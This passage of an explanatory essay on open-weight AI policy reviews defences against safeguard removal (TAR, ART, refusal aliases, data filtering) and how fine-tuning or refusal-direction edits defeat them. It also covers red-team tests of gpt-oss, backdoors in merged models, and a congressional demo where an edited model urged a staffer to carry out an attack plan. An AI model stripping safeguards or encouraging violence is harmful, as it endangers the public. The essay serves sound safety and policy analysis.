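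Another attempt to hide the signal replaces it with random substitutes and adjusts the rest of the network to read them correctly. Truong (2026) reports in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that this raised refusal after the edit by 2.2 points on Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points on Gemma 2 9B. But the rate of harmful output on Gemma stayed about the same, so the extra refusals may have replaced answers that were harmless or useless. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, the method reduced harm on Qwen 2.5 7B to very low levels, but only about half of the model's replies answered the question.

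None of these experiments tested fine-tuning on harmful examples. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude it, as do Brugere and colleagues, who call it a separate threat with its own defences. But an attacker can choose either method, and fine-tuning is cheap, so a defence that stops only the direct edit may add little to the attacker's cost.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make fine-tuning itself less effective. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeatedly simulates an attack on it. Each time, it fine-tunes the model on harmful data as an attacker would, measures the result, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The training minimises

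λ₁ × (success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

A model can do well in the simulation without stopping the attacker for long. When the researchers rewarded the model for a high error in the attacker's training, it learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.) Rewarding the model for remaining uncertain about harmful text worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

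They then tried up to 26 attacks, including some added because they had defeated earlier versions of TAR. They report that the safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and was far more resistant than 12 other safeguards when the models had similar general ability. This was an important result in 2024, when some researchers considered the problem unsolvable.

Later evaluations of TAR were much less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises two, by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), which both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues add that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps, often fewer.

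Safeguards are hard to protect partly because the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before release, while the attacker can study the finished model and choose a different one. *Fool's Gold* cites work showing that fine-tuning defeats this whole class of defences if the attacker adapts it to the defence and takes care to preserve the model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues' results for hardened models suggest the same.

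These defences are also designed to stop attackers from teaching the model something harmful, which attackers often don't need to do. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that simple, well-known attacks without harmful fine-tuning raised success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, attack and test.

The same researchers developed a defence called ART, which simulates removing a refusal direction at the point in the network where this does the most damage. *Fool's Gold* reports that variants of that attack still got past ART 49% to 68% of the time in the evaluation by ART's developers. Brugere and colleagues found a similar weakness on Qwen 2.5 7B, where ART reduced the harm score for the standard edit from 0.80 to 0.16, but another way of removing refusal still scored 0.60. They tested ART alone,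 although its developers meant it to be added to other defences.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make models that contain no dangerous knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to check some of these documents and keep the acceptable ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

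The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a version in which the model doesn't see the choices side by side. On the latter version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

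The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. They fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models resisted this better than models with the best safeguards added after training, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier methods had.

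That is still a small amount of computation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the larger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and these contain only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself would probably be harder to obtain, and nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

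The missing knowledge can also come from the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Filtering therefore protects less when an attacker has documents but can't understand them, or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model connected to a search engine adds little, because a person could search directly. That seems too optimistic if the person couldn't combine or interpret the results alone.

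Circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful subjects, made models worse at using the supplied text. Combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Adding false information to the training data didn't help either. The researchers had another model rewrite biology papers to include errors, expecting that models trained on them would know even less. Often the models' scores rose instead, perhaps because they still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to guess well.

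### Removing a refusal or relearning a skill

A model gives useful help with something harmful only if it is willing to answer and knows the answer. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance that it is willing and the chance that it knows are independent, so they can be multiplied.

| Model | Willing to answer | Knows the answer | Gives useful harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
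| Refusal training only | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The same model after removal of refusal | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Filtered model after removal of refusal | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Spreading or hiding refusal protects the percentages in the first column, while filtering lowers those in the second. An attacker who removes refusal from a filtered model still has to supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

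It is harder to tell whether TAR and circuit breaking remove knowledge or only suppress it, because both can make a model fail questions about a dangerous subject as if it had never learned the answers. O'Brien and colleagues ran a test that helps to distinguish removal from suppression. They fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology. Models protected by circuit breaking quickly started answering the specialist biology questions again. The articles were a poor source for the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the models' weights. The filtered models didn't improve after the same fine-tuning.

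This is the best evidence that filtering keeps a model from learning a capability and that the other methods mostly hide one it already has. But it comes from models that were weak for their size, had no chat training, and were tested on only one subject. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from what remains in its training data, or relearn them from fewer examples. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't protect a model that already exists. And it removes the knowledge for everyone, including people developing vaccines, though they can put their own documents in the prompt.

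Many kinds of harm require no special knowledge that developers could withhold from a model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove only the second ability. An open model's built-in protection against fraud and harassment will therefore still depend on refusals, which people can remove.

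## What do these attacks imply for releasing weights?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can disable it worldwide, as a company can with a model that runs only on its own servers. For example, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

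Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo a release. People disagree about what a developer should have to show before releasing weights, given that some users will remove the safeguards.

### Assuming that the safeguards are gone

Tse and colleagues would judge a release as if someone had already removed the model's safeguards. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, whose open models include GLM-5.3. They want developers to measure the most dangerous ability a well-resourced person could get from the weights by fine-tuning, because the released version's behaviour is weak evidence of that ability.

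Most users couldn't fine-tune a very large model, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. Tests therefore have to match the skills of the most capable person who might share an altered copy. Under this scheme, a developer publishes the weights without restriction only if the risk would be broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Otherwise it can delay release, offer the model through its own servers, or give vetted researchers access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on tiered release, similarly argues that developers should not release a model at all if they can't do so safely.

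Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the full weights came last. Staging gives defenders some time and may reveal problems early, but releasing the weights removes every control that the earlier stages had. By September 2026, a startup was selling access to an edited version of the model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

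OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing but kept its general ability. Next, they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

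OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had created training data for that skill.

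One of the internal tests contains explicit questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the human experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge of these threats.

Training gpt-oss on the hacking puzzles raised its scores on professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly and struggled with its tools.

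OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

The test may have missed some of what a real attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI was also judging a model that it wanted to release. But the method is more informative than counting refusals, and a developer with a smaller budget could afford the first step. The researchers thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, so the 2025 result can't be assumed to hold for later models.

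### Counting only the added risk

Withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reasoned this way in July 2024, when it recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet. It considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI applied the same standard alongside its worst-case test and found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

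How risky a release looks depends on what the developer compares the model with. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered model with unaltered DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do. Comparing it with the best closed models would lead to an underestimate, because those models are usually more capable and almost any open release looks harmless beside them. But the operator of a closed model can notice misuse and close the account. The fairest comparison is with help that an attacker could already get repeatedly without anyone stopping them.

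Small additions also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. Suppose that every release adds 5% to the total risk, and that a regulator approves each one because 5% is tolerable. After 15 releases the risk is

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

times what it was at the start, although no single decision looked serious. Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well for this reason. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

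The two standards can be used together. Low marginal risk is a good reason not to withhold a particular model, while absolute risk shows whether defences need to improve before the next release. The standards conflict when a model adds little risk but the existing risk is already too high. Blocking that release would achieve almost nothing, but allowing it makes later releases easier to excuse.

### What restriction would cost

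Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that open-weight models benefit the long-term development of AI and help make it more secure. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, says they have a "tremendous role", according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, but the argument doesn't depend on Huang's motives. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find the refusal direction, and Zhong and Raghunathan needed them to build their backdoor monitor. With open weights, hospitals can also keep patient records on their own machines, security teams can adapt a model to their own network, and people whose languages large companies neglect can train a model to use them.

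Restricting weight releases would also leave more power with a few companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many people at those companies sincerely hold their views about safety. But he told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models, which is a reason to be careful about letting them write the rules.

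Some supporters of openness add that American restrictions would mostly hand the market to China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the US government to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

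The Manhattan Institute concedes that these models would have to be capable enough to compete with Chinese ones but still safe enough to publish, and that the range that meets both conditions may be narrow. That range could also shrink, because each stronger Chinese release raises the capability an American model needs to compete, while the limit for safe release rises only if society gets better at defending itself. If evaluators test only the released version, with its refusals intact, they could approve a model that an edit requiring little compute would make dangerous.

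Developers can provide some of the benefits of open weights without a public download. Vetted researchers can study the weights under supervision, and a hosted model can serve most companies. But these options don't help people who need to work offline or don't want to depend on a foreign company's permission. How much harm a restriction does therefore depends on who would lose access and whether they have a reasonable substitute.

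### How long a restriction would last

Withholding one model delays public access only until another developer publishes something similar. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla of just over four months for general capability. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show by themselves that the gap is shrinking.

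A recent case fits the shorter estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited access to it. In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest open model from Z.AI (Zhipu in Chinese) could build complete cyber exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China repeats this finding and says that anyone could strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The finding about exploits comes from a competitor, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most cyber-capable open release so far.

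That would make the delay about five months, at least for this ability. Five months can help if defenders use the restricted model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get an equivalent. It helps less against a biological threat, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer to develop than most software patches. A restriction that covers only one country's developers also lasts only until developers elsewhere catch up.

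### Does compliance lead to harm?

In April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, let members of the House question models that lacked safeguards in a closed session. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE also gave reporters a comparison in which an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration and an edited one gave step-by-step instructions. Politico's report appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

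The committee invited the researchers back on 1 September to repeat the demonstration for all of Congress. A congressional staffer asked an edited model to plan a terrorist attack and then asked, "Should I do this?" The model told the staffer to go ahead, according to NCITE (2026). This supports the worry of NCITE's Samuel Hunter that such models encourage people as well as inform them.

The demonstrations showed that edited models answer dangerous questions quickly. One congressman said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a confident answer could be useless. Neither published account reports that anyone checked whether the plans would work or compared them with what a search engine provides.

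The best available test of whether language models' answers help people get results in the laboratory is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks resembling parts of the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the first group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the second, so access to a model made no detectable difference to the main outcome.

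So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

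The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025. Trained biologists might gain more, because they could recognise bad suggestions and carry out good ones, or they might gain less, because they already know what to do. Newer models may also give better help. The trial is good evidence against assuming that everyone who gets dangerous answers from a model becomes able to cause harm, but it can't show that a 2026 model without safeguards is harmless.

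In cybersecurity, a model connected to the right tools can act on its own answers. It can write a program, run it and try again, so the user needs less skill. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the two House committees, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing the model's refusals may have made no difference here, because security testing is legitimate work that models often help with. For example, gpt-oss attempted all of OpenAI's hacking tests before anyone altered it.

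### Acting on hosts and users

If dangerous weights will be published anyway, hosting platforms could also make altered copies harder to find. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to share responsibility for models that carry a tolerable but significant risk.

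A model that has lost its refusals doesn't neatly fit a rule about harmful purposes, since people also use such models for fiction and security research. A host could instead remove edited copies only if their dangerous abilities exceed some level. It would then keep a small role-play model but remove one that can hack into a bank. This would take more testing, but a few accounts supply most copies, so the host could test theirs first.

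Private copies and small files of weight differences would still circulate. Very large models are a partial exception, because most people have to rent servers to run them. The server companies could refuse customers who offer an edited model to the public, but they would have to learn about it first. Khawam argues that export controls can also work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

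Recent US proposals focus on users and on a model's country of origin. The Trump administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

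A model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it refuses harmful requests, so an American model without safeguards would pass these rules while a Chinese one with its safeguards intact would fail. Disclosing a model's origin makes more sense as a defense against hidden backdoors, because customers could at least find out whose weights they depend on. But the two House committees warn that people adapt and rename models and build them into other products without saying where they came from. Many companies might therefore not know what to disclose.

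### The rules in December 2026

US federal law doesn't require developers to have a model tested before they publish its weights. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

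On 4 August, the White House told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go through the tests, although officials might review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

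The exemption may protect open development, and a voluntary programme could hardly make Chinese developers take part. But the exemption means that the government looks less closely at models whose release nobody can reverse. If officials wait until they see an open model's abilities jump, the weights will probably already be public. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September that includes internal and external safety audits, but that it is also voluntary.

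Congress is considering several stricter proposals. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would also have to resubmit a model after substantial changes. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Democratic sponsor of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats take control of both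 chambers in January 2027, but Trump still opposes anything he thinks could slow the industry.

For now, states have moved further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It applies to open and closed models, but it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing one.

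The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of most other open general-purpose models don't have to supply technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

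People who merely edit a model mostly escape these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose someone spends $200 on fine-tuning, at $2 an hour for a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. They get 100 hours, or

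100 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰

calculations, which is about 23,000 times too few to count. Even a million dollars would pay for only a fifth of the limit. Computing is a reasonable measure of how much someone adds to a model's abilities, but removing a safeguard takes very little of it. Other laws can still apply to what that person does with the model.

### Who answers for a backdoored component?

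Planting a backdoor that steals data or gets an intruder past a login is probably a crime in most countries. It is harder to find the author and prove intent. The account that uploaded the model may be anonymous, and a known author could claim to have trained on poisoned data unknowingly. After an attack like BadMerging, the author could also blame the base model, because the attack strengthens a weakness that the base model already had.

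A host usually has no way of knowing what is in the model files it stores. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host generally isn't liable for illegal material from users until it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. American law also gives websites broad protection from liability for what their users post, though it is unclear how far this covers model weights. A strict duty to detect backdoors would be unreasonable while detectors miss new kinds of attack. The law could reasonably require a host to keep records of who uploaded a file, remove it after a credible report, and warn everyone who downloaded it. The warning matters most, because deleting the original file doesn't affect merged models that already contain it.

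The person who merged the components is the easiest to hold responsible, particularly if they sell the result. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company sells a product that contains free software from a non-commercial author, an injured person can claim against the company but not the author. An author who supplied the component commercially can also be liable.

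The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. A builder whose model contained a well-hidden backdoor might try to use it. Courts would then have to decide whether the defect was the backdoor itself, which existing scanners might have missed, or the builder's avoidable decision to give an untraceable model access to something important.

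The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for certain harms, such as injury and damage to their property. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its contract with the builder. The builder could recover little from the component's author, since open licences usually disclaim all warranties.

It makes sense to put most of the responsibility on commercial builders, even though they can't reliably detect a backdoor. They choose the components, and they can record where each one came from, refuse anonymous contributions and limit what the finished model is allowed to do. A hobbyist who shares a merged model for free has fewer resources and less control over how others use it. Hobbyists could be asked to list the components and coefficients, which would take little effort and would let anyone who later built a product on the merge know what was in it.
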